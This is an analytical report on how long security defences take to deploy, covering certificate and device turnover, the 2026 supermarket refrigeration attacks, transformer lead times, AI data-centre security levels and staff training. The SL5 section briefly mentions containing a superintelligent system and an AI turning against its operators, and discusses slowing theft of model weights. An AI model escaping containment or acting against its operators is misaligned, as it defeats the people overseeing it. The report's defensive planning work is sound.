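Google planned to introduce quantum-resistant certificates with a small group of experienced log operators in the first quarter of 2027, then admit other authorities to a separate quantum-resistant root store in the third. In December it said it was working with authorities to make the certificates available "very early next year". Even on that schedule, most authorities could not issue them until at least the second half of 2027.

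Encryption has moved to quantum-resistant methods faster than certificates have. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* reports that Firefox has supported quantum-resistant encryption since October 2024 and that 52% of the secure connections it starts now use it. Upgrading the rest depends mainly on website operators updating their servers. No public authority yet issues quantum-resistant certificates. If a discovery broke the stronger ordinary signatures as well as P-256, browser makers could stop trusting those signatures within hours, but they would have no replacement public certificates to offer websites.

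## Hardware that must be replaced device by device

Some weaknesses last until somebody removes the device, as with a payment terminal whose cryptographic key is fixed in its chip or a router whose maker no longer writes updates. Some protections are built into the processor, so people get them only by buying new devices.

Fleet turnover is the time newer devices take to replace an installed population. If devices last L years and owners replace them at a steady rate, the share replaced after t years is t/L, up to 100%. The same formula applies to expiring certificates, but browsers block expired certificates, and nothing similar forces the owner of an old controller to replace it.

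If a device lasts L years, normal production replaces 1/L of the devices each year, so replacing all of them within T years takes L/T times the normal output. The table applies both formulas to a phone that lasts three years and an industrial controller that lasts twenty.

| Window | Phones replaced normally | Controllers replaced normally | Output needed to replace every phone | Output needed to replace every controller |
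|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 2% | 0.3% | 52 times normal | 348 times normal |
| Six months | 17% | 2.5% | 6 times normal | 40 times normal |
| Three years | 100% | 15% | Normal | 6.7 times normal |

Real replacement is less even. If a device is equally likely to fail in any year of its life, the share replaced after t years is 1 − e^(−t/L), where L is the average life. With an average life of three years, 63% of phones are replaced after three years. Three years is also a short life for a phone. Apple's February 2026 figures for iOS 26 imply that models more than four years old made up at least a tenth of the iPhones in use.

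### Memory tagging, from design to phone

Google and Microsoft have each traced roughly 70% of the serious flaws in major products to memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Memory tagging catches many of these errors as they happen. The processor gives each 16-byte block of memory one of 16 tags and puts a matching tag in the pointer, the address a program uses to reach the block. If the two tags differ, the processor can stop the program. An attacker who guesses a tag at random succeeds one time in 16.

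Arm, which designs the architecture that nearly all phone processors use, announced memory tagging in September 2018. Google's Pixel 8 gave owners a way to turn it on in October 2023. Apple released a stricter version, on by default, with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, and described it as the result of about five years of work. Default protection arrived seven years after Arm's announcement.

If every phone sold from September 2025 had the feature and phones lasted three years, half of all phones would have it by March 2027 and all of them by September 2028. Actual coverage must be well behind this, because Apple makes only about a fifth of new phones and kept selling older models without it.

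Phone makers may be able to shorten the wait by including protective hardware before they need it. The Pixel 8 shipped with memory tagging turned off, because tagging uses some memory, slows the phone somewhat and can crash apps that contain errors. On phones that already have the hardware, makers can deploy the protection in days by changing a setting.

### Orders to retire unsupported devices

Edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, sit between an organisation's network and the internet. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) defines a device as unsupported when its manufacturer has stopped issuing patches and monitoring it for defects. On 5 February 2026, CISA ordered US civilian federal agencies to remove unsupported edge devices.

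The order required agencies to install supported software immediately where they could do so without disrupting critical work. They had three months to report which devices on a CISA list they owned. They have until February 2027 to remove the listed devices whose support has ended, and until August 2027 to remove all other unsupported edge devices. By February 2028 they must have a process for finding ageing devices before support ends.

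Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that twelve months gave agencies time for a thorough inventory and let them spread purchases over more than one budget year, according to Federal News Network's *CISA tells agencies to identify, upgrade unsupported edge devices* (2026). Agencies carry most of the cost themselves, and the order exempts operational technology, according to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate*. That exemption covers the pumps, breakers and refrigeration units that owners replace most slowly. Even with legal force, the order would produce little more than a list within six months.

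### The refrigeration attacks

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets and set them to defrost. The attack affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, according to the finance minister's figures in *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets, French gov't says* (The Korea Times, 2026). Some units reportedly reached 50°C, and a few caught fire. Nobody has confirmed how the attackers got in, and Eurasia Review found no public evidence that they used AI agents.

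Danfoss, the Danish maker of much of the equipment, said that most of the affected controllers were older models that no longer received updates or newer ones running outdated software. It had released fixes for the newer model in 2025. *Authentication bypass in Danfoss System-Managers models SM800 & SC255* (Sicchio, 2023) records that the security firm Synacktiv reported a way to bypass the login on older models in February 2023. Danfoss replied that only products past their end of life were affected and recommended protecting the network around them. Synacktiv published the flaw that May, more than three years before the attacks. It is unclear whether the attackers used it. Between its publication and the attacks, normal turnover would have replaced only about 17% of controllers with twenty-year lives.

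After the attack, French owners disconnected controllers much faster than anyone could have replaced them. Censys saw 1,825 Danfoss control panels exposed to the internet in France on 11 October and 537 on 14 October (Poireault, 2026, *France*). The half-life was about 1.7 days, compared with about 18 days for the early weeks of patching in the Qualys data. Panels with current and outdated software disappeared at about the same rate, so owners were not patching. Outside France, exposed panels fell by only 17% in three days, from 1,166 to 966.

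Owners elsewhere in Europe had three weeks' warning before the second wave on the night of 1 November. The wave still hit more than 100 shops in at least ten more countries, according to IntelFusions' *Over 5,000 fridge systems still exposed after store attacks* (2026), which summarises research by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Days later, more than 5,000 devices from the manufacturers the French authorities had named were still reachable from the internet.

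Britain made better use of its warning, which came in late October when a refrigeration consultancy found a login flaw in the country's most popular controllers, made by the British company RDM. Supermarkets and government agencies disconnected thousands of them from the internet, sometimes by pulling out network cables, and patched them before any known attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Thousands of vulnerable fridges patched against cyberattacks in secret operation*.

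### What disconnection buys

Taking a controller off the internet stops strangers from reaching it directly, and the refrigeration can usually keep running under local control. The owner loses remote monitoring, which can be important. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* describes a Normandy supermarket where a monitoring team noticed strange temperatures and alerted the manager. His equipment was working again the same day, though he threw out €3,000 worth of food. Network Security Magazine's *Six Unpatched Danfoss Refrigeration Controller Flaws Could Allow Remote Takeover Without Login* recommends restoring monitoring through a protected connection and checking contracts and insurance before cutting off a service company.

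Disconnection can also leave some routes open. A controller may have an unlisted mobile modem or remain accessible to a contractor. On the night of the second wave, attackers reprogrammed cold rooms at three French blood service sites to reach 110°C, and staff intervened, according to Sekoia's *The Cold Chain on Fire*. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026) traces that incident to an attack on Coolworld, a refrigeration equipment supplier. An owner who had closed every direct connection could still be exposed through a supplier like this.

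Replacing the old controllers with the newer Danfoss model would not have been enough either. *Don't bother patching*, by the Dutch security consultancy Midnight Blue, describes several ways to take over that model without logging in, found after less than an hour of manual inspection. It advises owners to reduce exposure before spending time on patches. Danfoss confirmed a critical flaw in the same series on 20 November and promised a fix in a later version. The controllers also do not check at startup that their software is genuine, so an attacker's code can survive a factory reset or an update, and the owner may have to replace the device. Supported hardware can receive a fix, but it too needs to stay off the open internet.

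### Huawei and ZTE equipment in rural networks

Equipment that customers depend on for service has to keep running until its replacement is ready. In March 2020 a US law set up a programme to pay smaller telephone and internet companies to remove equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, which the government considered a security risk. A rural company could not switch off its towers without cutting off its customers' phone service, so it had to build the new network beside the old one, move customers across and then dismantle the old equipment.

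Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, put the approved costs at $4.98 billion, so it could pay only about 40% of each claim. Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, four years and nine months after the law. Companies also asked for more time because of bad weather and shortages of equipment and tower crews.

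The early money ran out because Congress had set the sum before companies filed their detailed claims, not because the physical task was unexpectedly large. Taking a priced inventory first could have avoided years of waiting for funds.

### Secure Boot certificates

Secure Boot protects a computer before Windows starts. The firmware, the basic software stored on the main circuit board, checks that each program loaded during this time has a signature from a trusted certificate. Most Windows computers relied on Microsoft certificates from 2011, which expired between June and October 2026.

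Microsoft sent the new certificates through Windows Update, but a computer's firmware accepts changes to its list of trusted certificates only if a higher key has signed them. Microsoft holds one of these higher keys, which also had to be replaced. The computer's manufacturer usually holds the key above it, so Microsoft needed manufacturers to approve the new key for their machines. Some computers also needed a firmware update from the manufacturer before they would accept the new certificates correctly.

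Microsoft began replacing the certificates in February 2024, 28 months before the first one expired. Computers that miss the update still start and run Windows, but they cannot receive new protections for the early part of startup. In the coverage formula, the manufacturer's cooperation limits M, however quickly Microsoft sends the update. A computer whose maker has gone out of business may remain without the new protections until it is replaced.

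### Quantum-resistant cryptography

Encrypted connections begin with a key exchange, in which the two ends agree on a secret. As the Firefox figures show, quantum-resistant key exchange spread quickly, because each end could add it in software and fall back on the old method if the other end lacked it. It was also urgent, since an attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it years later. The US standards agency NIST began its selection process in 2016 and published the first finished standards in August 2024.

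Signatures are harder to change, because the device that checks a signature must already have the right public key and program. Many devices keep the key that verifies their updates in permanent memory so that an attacker cannot replace it, which means the owner cannot replace it either. If someone learned to forge that type of signature, the device would accept malicious firmware as a genuine update.

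A controller installed in 2026 with a twenty-year life could still depend on a quantum-vulnerable key in 2046. NIST's 2024 draft plan would end the use of today's common public-key methods after 2035. Even if every controller sold from 2026 had quantum-resistant hardware, normal turnover would replace only 45% of installed controllers by 2035. The White House estimated in 2024 that moving civilian federal systems to quantum-resistant methods would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. In December 2026, the NSA called for a faster move.

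### Which limits money can relax

Owners can pay for scanners and staff to build an inventory, but the staff still have to find equipment that nobody recorded. The Swedish grocer ICA said that all 23 of its affected stores had connected their refrigeration outside its centrally managed network, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*. A central list of that network might have missed every one of them. Inventories are cheap compared with new equipment and also help owners disconnect devices, so owners have little reason to wait for a crisis to make one.

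Funding removes a budget limit, but it can take a long time to arrive, as it did for the rural telephone companies. A government could approve a fund in advance and set the conditions for releasing it.

The number of available installers limits replacement more for some equipment than for others. If 500 technicians could each replace one supermarket's controller a day, they would cover 10,000 supermarkets in 20 working days, and overtime or contractors from similar trades could shorten that. Tower crews are harder to find. Distance matters too, since the security company Forescout counted 12,976 exposed refrigeration services in 99 countries (Ahmed, 2026, *12,976 Refrigeration Controls Found Exposed Online in 99 Countries*).

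Once a crisis has begun, production is the limit that extra money does least to ease. One owner can pay for earlier delivery, but another owner then waits longer. If controllers are normally replaced every twenty years, replacing all of them in six months would take 40 times normal output, and no factory keeps that much capacity in reserve. A new chip feature may also need years of design before production can start.

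Small fleets can avoid the production limit by buying spares in advance. At an assumed €5,000 each, one spare controller for each of the 10,000 French supermarkets would cost €50 million in total. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw* cites reports that the October attack cost "tens of millions of euros" in a single day. However, the spares would age in storage, and the Danfoss flaws show that a whole stockpile could share one serious defect.

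## Heavy equipment, construction and permits

Manufacturers usually build each large power transformer for one particular site, so utilities often can't keep a standard spare the way a supermarket can keep a spare refrigeration controller. These transformers change the voltage of electricity on its way from power stations to cities. Attackers can wreck heavy equipment through its computers alone. In a 2007 test at the Idaho National Laboratory, researchers destroyed a diesel generator by remotely opening and closing its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. A similar attack on grid equipment would do its damage in minutes, and replacing the equipment could take years.

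### The longest sequence of steps

Lead time runs from the decision to start a measure until it is in working use. In a large project, some steps can run side by side, while others can begin only when an earlier step has finished. For each step,

finish date = duration + latest finish date among the steps it depends on

Applying this rule to the whole project gives its lead time, which is the length of the longest sequence of dependent steps. Project managers call this sequence the critical path. Shortening a step outside it does not bring the finish date forward.

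Suppose an electricity company spends 6 months designing a new substation, then applies for permits and orders a transformer at the same time. The permits take 24 months and the transformer takes 30. Crews can start the 12 months of site work only when the permits arrive. Installation and testing take 4 months and need both the finished site and the transformer. The steps that depend on the permits take 6 + 24 + 12 + 4 = 46 months from the start of design, and those that depend on the transformer take 6 + 30 + 4 = 40 months.

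| Change to the example | Sequence through the permits | Sequence through the transformer | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 months | 40 months | 46 months |
| Permits take 12 months | 34 months | 40 months | 40 months |
| Government waives the permits | 22 months | 40 months | 40 months |
| Transformer already in stock | 46 months | 10 months | 46 months |
| Permits waived and transformer in stock | 22 months | 10 months | 22 months |

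Waiving the permits removes a 24-month step but saves only 6 months. Having a transformer in stock saves no time by itself. Doing both saves 24 months.

### Why transformers take so long

The US Department of Energy counts a transformer as large if it can carry at least 100 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 100 megawatts. These transformers weigh about 100 to 400 tons. Each has to match the expected load and the voltages of the lines on both sides, and its impedance, which affects how much current flows in a short circuit, has to suit the equipment around it. It also has to fit its foundation and the bridges on the way to the site.

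Most of the factory work on a transformer happens in a fixed order. Engineers finish the design and the factory buys materials. Workers cut thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, which magnetises easily in one direction, and stack them into a core. Others wind insulated copper into coils, largely by hand. They fit the coils to the core and dry the assembly under vacuum, because moisture damages the paper insulation. They then put it in a tank, fill the tank with oil and test the transformer at high voltage. If it fails, they may have to take it apart and repeat several steps. After it passes, they drain the oil, move the transformer by special railcar or heavy trailer, and refill and retest it on site.

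Steel, factory space and skilled workers all limit transformer output. Only one US company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes grain-oriented electrical steel. The US Commerce Department found that the country imported about four-fifths of its large power transformers in 2019, so American buyers also compete for slots in foreign factories.

In 2010 the average time from order to delivery of a large power transformer was 5 to 12 months from US factories and 6 to 16 months from foreign ones, according to the Department of Energy. In 2024 a US presidential advisory council on infrastructure put the wait at 80 to 210 weeks, or about 18 to 48 months. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in February 2025 that buyers worldwide waited up to four years for a large unit. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated US averages of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that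 connect generators to the grid. *WS4*, a catalogue of work by EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, describes longer transformer lead times than in 2025 and record orders for gas turbines.

Wood Mackenzie's 128 weeks is about 29 months, 17 months more than the slow end of the range for US factories in 2010. Factories still build transformers in much the same way, so most of the increase is probably time that orders spend in the queue. Shortages of parts such as bushings, the insulated connectors on top of the tank, cause some of the delay.

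The wait for transformers keeps growing for as long as orders exceed output. If factories can make 100 a year and customers order 120, the backlog grows by 20 units and the wait by 2.4 months each year. A data centre campus that uses 1,000 megawatts needs at least four 300-megavolt-ampere transformers, plus backups. The electricity company may need more to bring that much power to the site, and each new gas turbine that supplies it normally needs one too.

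Manufacturers are expanding, but new factories also take time to build. In September 2025 Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million transformer plant in Virginia and said production would begin in 2028. The plant might help a defender with three years to prepare, but not one with six months.

### What spare transformers change

A utility with a suitable spare transformer doesn't have to wait for a factory slot or for a new unit to be built. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security and its industry partners tested three transformers designed for emergencies. Crews moved them by road from St. Louis to Houston, installed them and switched them on in less than a week. Each weighed less than a normal unit because it handled only one of the three phases of the power supply, and the set could replace a range of common transformers. Mobile transformers on trailers can restore supply in about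 a day, but they are too small for the main transmission substations.

US electricity companies also share spare transformers through a programme the industry set up after the 11 September 2001 attacks. These pools work well when a few units fail. They may run out if attackers damage many substations in one night, and a spare with the wrong voltages is of little use. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. The owner rerouted power to avoid a large blackout and repaired the substation in 27 days. If the 17 transformers had been beyond repair, the company would have needed matching spares or had to wait for a factory to build replacements.

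Spares can help within a three-week window, but buyers have to join the ordinary queue for them years earlier. Governments could reduce the number of different spares needed by encouraging companies to use a few standard designs, though older substations with unusual voltages would still need their own spares.

### Security levels for AI data centres

Data centres hold the weights, or parameters, of the most capable AI models. A thief who copied the weights of a dangerous model could run it without its developer's safeguards. Defenders normally have months before open-weight models catch up, but they would not have that time against the thief.

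RAND (2024), a US research organisation, defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers that each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

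RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 at the time and that some of the work might take years. It generally advises organisations to finish one level before spending heavily on the next, but says those that need to climb several levels within a few years should start the slowest measures from the higher levels immediately. A lab that reached SL3 before considering the walls of its next data centre would have to do two long jobs one after the other.

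The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Anyone commissioning a building to withstand such operations therefore has to choose a specification that experts still dispute.

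### The 43 controls of the SL5 standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the first draft of such a specification in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security staff from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. The draft covers only measures that the group thinks organisations must plan years ahead. The web edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026), last updated on 4 June, lists 43 controls, or specific security requirements.

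Some controls could belong in two groups, but sorting them by their main subject gives this division:

| Subject | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 5 | Interlocking double doors, protection against leaked radio signals, hardened cable routes |
| Hardware and its suppliers | 22 | AI chips that keep the host computer out of their memory, tamper protection, inspection of parts |
| Staff | 6 | Vetting at five levels, two people for sensitive actions |
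| Network isolation | 4 | No outside connections, a hard cap on outgoing data |
| Screening data and software | 6 | Quarantine for outside data, approved software only |

About three-quarters of the controls in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* concern facilities, hardware or staff. A separate chapter sets rules for constructing the building, based on US standards for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an enclosure without gaps, normally with no windows, and builders must include shielding against radio signals from the start as far as practicable. The document also notes that physical attacks matter more once planners take state attackers into account.

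Thiergart and colleagues write that keeping SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 "requires starting now". They published the draft in March 2026, 21 months before the start of 2028 and 45 months before the end of 2029. The task force also wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. A company with only six months available could meet that schedule only if it had completed all the preparation and made the decision immediately.

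Chips provide the best support for the claim. Designers have to add features such as memory isolation before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues find gaps in current products, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which rely on the host computer's processor for some protections. Apple spent about five years developing its stricter memory tagging for phones. If comparable features for AI chips took as long from March 2026, they would arrive in 2031, so starting now may already be too late for some hardware. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time. As a partial workaround, it suggests having chips run only fixed, pre-checked bundles of operations, which needs no help from the chip maker but could make the system harder to build.

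The case for rushing is weaker for other measures. The draft does not estimate how long construction, vetting or chip development would take, so readers can't work out which sequence of steps would take longest. Within weeks, a company could require two people to approve any use of the weights. Other controls depend on research that nobody can schedule, such as finding reliable ways to detect data that attackers have designed to corrupt a model.

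A hardware cap on outgoing data might be comparatively quick to add. If a model's weights occupy 10 terabytes and the connection physically cannot send more than 1 megabyte a second, copying them out takes 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, which gives guards time to notice. The method relies on the weights being much larger than the data that legitimate users need to send out. RAND's experts disagreed about it, with some calling it very useful and others saying it would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. The cap is easier to justify for a closed research network than for a service with millions of customers.

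In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She also argued that no design could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, though strong containment could gain time. The 2026 draft contains no measures aimed specifically at an AI system that turns against its operators, although many of its defences against spies would also hinder such a system.

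### From a feasibility study to a full-scale building

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the US government lead a two- to three-year programme. For facilities, the government would first study what an SL5 data centre requires and whether it could convert existing buildings. It would then run small pilot sites that could operate models but not train large new ones. It would build full-scale facilities, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, only after the pilots succeeded.

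If the programme had started in March 2026, it would have ended between March 2028 and March 2029, which roughly matches the task force's target. Each month's delay in starting would push the end back a month, unless the government overlapped the stages. Nevo gives no separate duration for each stage, so the estimate is hard to check.

The pilots could be useful well before the full-scale buildings open. Nevo suggests they could house a model in an emergency, if it turns out to be dangerous after training. Moving one model into an existing secure building could take only weeks. The building would need enough chips to run the model, and the company would have to delete or secure every other copy.

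A reasonable objection is that the government would be spending billions before experts agree on what SL5 needs. Nevo's answer is to develop the tools without requiring companies to use them immediately. Waiting also has drawbacks. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US policy institute IAPS, argues that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to add later, and that some features have to be included from the start. Companies are already building data centres that they will use in 2028 and 2029, so they are choosing walls and cable routes before anyone knows whether the sites will need SL5.

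Official standards for those choices lag behind construction. Speakers presented the SL5 standard and a RAND standard for SL3 at a July 2026 workshop, whose agenda NIST (2026) published. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft produced for NIST that month, covers the computing environment but leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate initiative. Apart from chips, those are the slowest parts to change.

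### Time for permits and time for building

Getting permission for a power line can take much longer than building it. Developers proposed SunZia, a line of about 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006. The US government approved a route in 2015, the developers later changed it, and the government gave final approval in May 2023. Crews began work that September, about 17 years after the proposal, and planned to finish in 2026. Permitting accounted for only part of those 17 years, because the developers also had to find customers and money and settle a dispute over a military testing range.

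The IEA reported in 2023 that new grid infrastructure often takes 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and complete. In the United States, that time can include preparing an environmental impact statement, which federal agencies must do before approving projects with major effects. Statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, also mentions states and localities that have imposed moratoriums on building data centres.

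Governments can remove permitting delays quickly. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany needed terminals to import liquefied natural gas by sea. A law passed that spring let authorities skip the usual environmental impact assessment for certain terminals. Workers drove the first piles at Wilhelmshaven in May, and the terminal opened about seven months later, on 17 December. Germany also leased a ship that could store the liquid and turn it back into gas. Without the ship, the country would still have had to wait for tanks and processing equipment.

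The AI company xAI said it took 122 days to build the first stage of its Colossus computer in Memphis in 2024. It used an empty factory and brought in gas turbines on trailers, which it initially ran without air-pollution permits. The company argued that temporary turbines did not need permits, but environmental groups disputed this. An existing building and mobile power can shorten an ordinary data-centre project, but an old factory does not have the continuous shielded enclosure that the SL5 standard requires.

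### Respirators and air cleaning

Some defences need large quantities of simple goods. If an AI system helped someone create a dangerous airborne pathogen, the people who keep food, water and electricity flowing would need respirators, masks that seal to the face and filter the air. In March 2020 the US health department estimated that the country could need 3.5 billion N95 respirators, a common disposable type, in a severe year-long pandemic. The national stockpile held less than 1% of that.

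3M doubled its worldwide respirator output to about 100 million a month within roughly two months in early 2020, using idle machines it had kept after the SARS outbreak of 2003. Doubling output again took most of the rest of the year because the company needed new equipment. The filter layer, a web of very fine, electrically charged plastic fibres, was a common bottleneck because only a few companies build the large machines that make it. One of them, Reifenhäuser in Germany, advertised delivery in three and a half months in 2020, which was unusually fast.

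Regulators could act faster than factories could increase production. In March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed hospitals to use respirators that the government had approved only for industrial work. This made existing stock available within days but did not add any new respirators.

Essential workers would need far fewer respirators if they used reusable ones. If 50 million workers each used one disposable respirator a day, they would need 1.5 billion a month, 15 times 3M's worldwide output in spring 2020. They would need only 50 million reusable rubber respirators, plus replacement filters. At an assumed $30 each, the respirators would cost $1.5 billion, and factories making 5 million a month could supply them in ten months. A government could therefore buy enough during a three-year window, but after a three-week warning workers would have only what was already in stock.

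Air cleaners can help people who cannot wear a mask all day. The Corsi–Rosenthal box, which engineers developed in 2020, is an ordinary fan taped to four or five furnace filters. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, measured versions that produced about 600 to 850 cubic feet of clean air a minute. At 700, one box would clean a 9,000-cubic-foot classroom's volume of air nearly five times an hour. Volunteers can build a box in less than an hour. However, many of the filters use the same kind of charged fibre as respirators, so a rush for both would strain the machines that make it. Schools that stored filters beforehand would avoid this competition.

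### What money and emergency powers can shorten

History gives some reason to think these delays would shrink in a real emergency. In the Second World War, US shipyards cut the time to build a Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, from about 240 days for the first to an average of about 42. A government that spent freely and suspended the rules could surely beat today's lead times, but by how much depends on why each step is slow.

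| Step | Main cause of delay | What money or emergency powers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental review and building consent | Rules | Waive or shorten them in days or weeks |
| Waiting for a transformer factory | Queue | Move one buyer forward and others back |
| Winding, drying and testing a transformer | Physical work | Add shifts and standard designs, saving part of the time |
| Moving a transformer of several hundred tons | Physical work and rules | Waive road permits, but not strengthen a bridge overnight |
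| Hardening concrete foundations | Physical process | Use fast-setting mixes, saving weeks |
| Adding protections to AI chips | Design and factory work | Fund more engineers, with limited gains once design has begun |
| Vetting staff | Rules and queue | Allow supervised work before vetting is complete |
| Making more filter material | Queue, then physical work | Pay for new machines, which still take months |

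Governments can remove most of the delays caused by rules, though opponents may sue. Some rules prevent harm, such as fires started by badly sited power lines, so waiving them can create another risk.

As with refrigeration controllers, moving one buyer up the queue makes the others wait longer. A hospital moved to the front might get its transformer two years sooner, but it would still have to wait for the factory to make it. If the 2010 figure of 5 to 12 months from US factories is a fair guide, a buyer might just receive a transformer within six months, with almost no time left to install it. Three weeks would not be enough without a spare.

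Factory methods can speed up the physical work, as they did for the Liberty ships. Builders made more than 2,700 of them to one design, welded large sections in advance and learned from each ship, but they first had to build new shipyards. Transformer makers could do something similar with standard designs, but a secure data centre would be one of the first of its kind, so early builders would have few past projects to learn from.

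Money helps most when it allows steps to overlap. In the substation example, a company that waited for its permits before ordering the transformer would have a lead time of 6 + 24 + 30 + 4 = 64 months instead of 46. Ordering early saves 18 months, but the company would lose money if the authorities refused permission. Assuming the transformer costs $5 million, the chance of refusal is 20%, and the company could resell it for half price, the expected loss is 0.2 × $2.5 million, or $500,000. The US government accepted a similar risk in 2020 when it paid companies to make COVID-19 vaccines before trials had finished.

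Steps are harder to overlap when a later one depends on what people learn from an earlier one. Crews could pour the foundations of a full-scale SL5 data centre while engineers were still testing a pilot, but if the tests showed that the cable routes were insecure, the crews might have to break up the concrete and start again.

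## Training security and emergency staff

A utility with a spare transformer still needs a crew that can install it safely. Training lag is the time from recruiting someone to trusting them to act alone. It has up to five stages: recruitment, vetting (background checks), instruction, supervised practice and licensing. Some stages can overlap, but instruction in a skill must come before practice.

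### How long four jobs take to learn

These are US figures, except those for security analysts, which come from an international survey.

| Role | Before the main training | Instruction and supervised practice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security analyst, entry level | 1–3 months to fill the post | 4–9 months | 5–12 months |
| Paramedic | A basic course of 3–4 weeks, an intermediate course, and work experience | 30–45 weeks | 8–11 months, plus the intermediate course and work experience |
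| Power line worker | Usually a high school diploma | 3–4 years | 3–4 years |
| Nuclear reactor operator | 18–27 months of power plant experience | 18–24 months | 3–4¼ years |

The analyst figures are the most common answers in ISC2's *Cybersecurity Hiring Trends Report* (2025), which surveyed 929 hiring managers in six countries in December 2024. These are managers' estimates, and ISC2 sells certificates to beginners, so it benefits if training looks quick. Hiring was slower in a survey by ISACA (2025), another professional association, where 38% of respondents said an entry-level post takes three to six months to fill. After this training, beginners can handle only simple tasks alone. Just 18% of the managers in the ISC2 survey thought an entry-level employee could handle cloud security, so training someone to lead the response to a serious break-in takes much longer.

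Paramedics start as emergency medical technicians (EMTs), who give basic care such as oxygen and CPR. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *EMTs and Paramedics*, they typically work as EMTs before entering a paramedic programme, which usually includes supervised field practice, and then need a state licence. The weeks in the table assume 40 hours of study a week and use course lengths from Explore Health Careers, a careers guide whose other figures are more than a decade old.

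Line workers repair high-voltage cables, often from poles and towers, where a mistake can kill. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers* says apprentices can do most tasks without supervision after three or four years.

Reactor operators take about as long to train. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, accepts candidates with 18 months of experience at a nuclear plant or on a military reactor, or 27 months at another kind of power plant. They then train at one particular plant, usually for 18 to 24 months, and take written and practical exams. NRC rules also require a company building a new plant to have its training programme running 18 months before it loads fuel.

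### Security clearances

Some defenders also need clearance to see classified information, and the draft standard for the most secure AI data centres calls for vetting at five levels. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out most US background investigations. According to the latest averages reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, a first Top Secret clearance for an employee of a defence contractor takes 243 days (20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide), and a Secret clearance takes 197.

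Waiting for a Top Secret clearance before training an analyst would stretch the lag from 5–12 months to 13–20, but most employers don't have to wait. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) estimates that about 80% of people in vetting can start work on a preliminary decision, which relies on fingerprints and a few quick checks. These decisions took an average of 23 days for high-risk posts in early 2026, according to *DCSA Processing Times*, a post on a job-board blog. However, the 80% estimate is based on incomplete returns from agencies, and people who start this way may still have to wait before they can see classified material.

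Official figures can make clearances look much quicker than they are. The council's 60-day figure for high-risk cases covers only the investigation and leaves out the slowest 10%. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance increased between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

AI may shorten the investigation. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports DCSA's own claim about its tools. Even if the investigation took no time, 146 of the 243 days would remain unless officials also started and decided cases faster. A rush of recruits would lengthen the wait. DCSA's pending investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the April–June quarter, partly because agencies submitted a surge of requests.

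### Why more money saves little time

A larger training budget can pay for more trainees, but each still needs months of practice beside someone experienced. Money was not the main shortage in the ISC2 survey, where three-quarters of managers had a budget for developing junior staff and training a beginner most often cost between $1,000 and $5,000. Half of the organisations offered no mentoring, and their main reasons included a lack of people able or willing to mentor (36%) and a lack of time (32%).

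Teaching also takes experienced staff away from their own work. Suppose ten analysts take on ten trainees. Each trainee uses 30% of an experienced analyst's time and does 20% of a full analyst's work. Until the trainees finish, the team does the work of 10 − 3 + 2 = 9 analysts. If a bigger budget pays for twenty trainees, the team does the work of 10 − 6 + 4 = 8. The larger intake makes the team much stronger after six or nine months, but if an attack comes in the third month, the team is weaker than if the manager had hired nobody.

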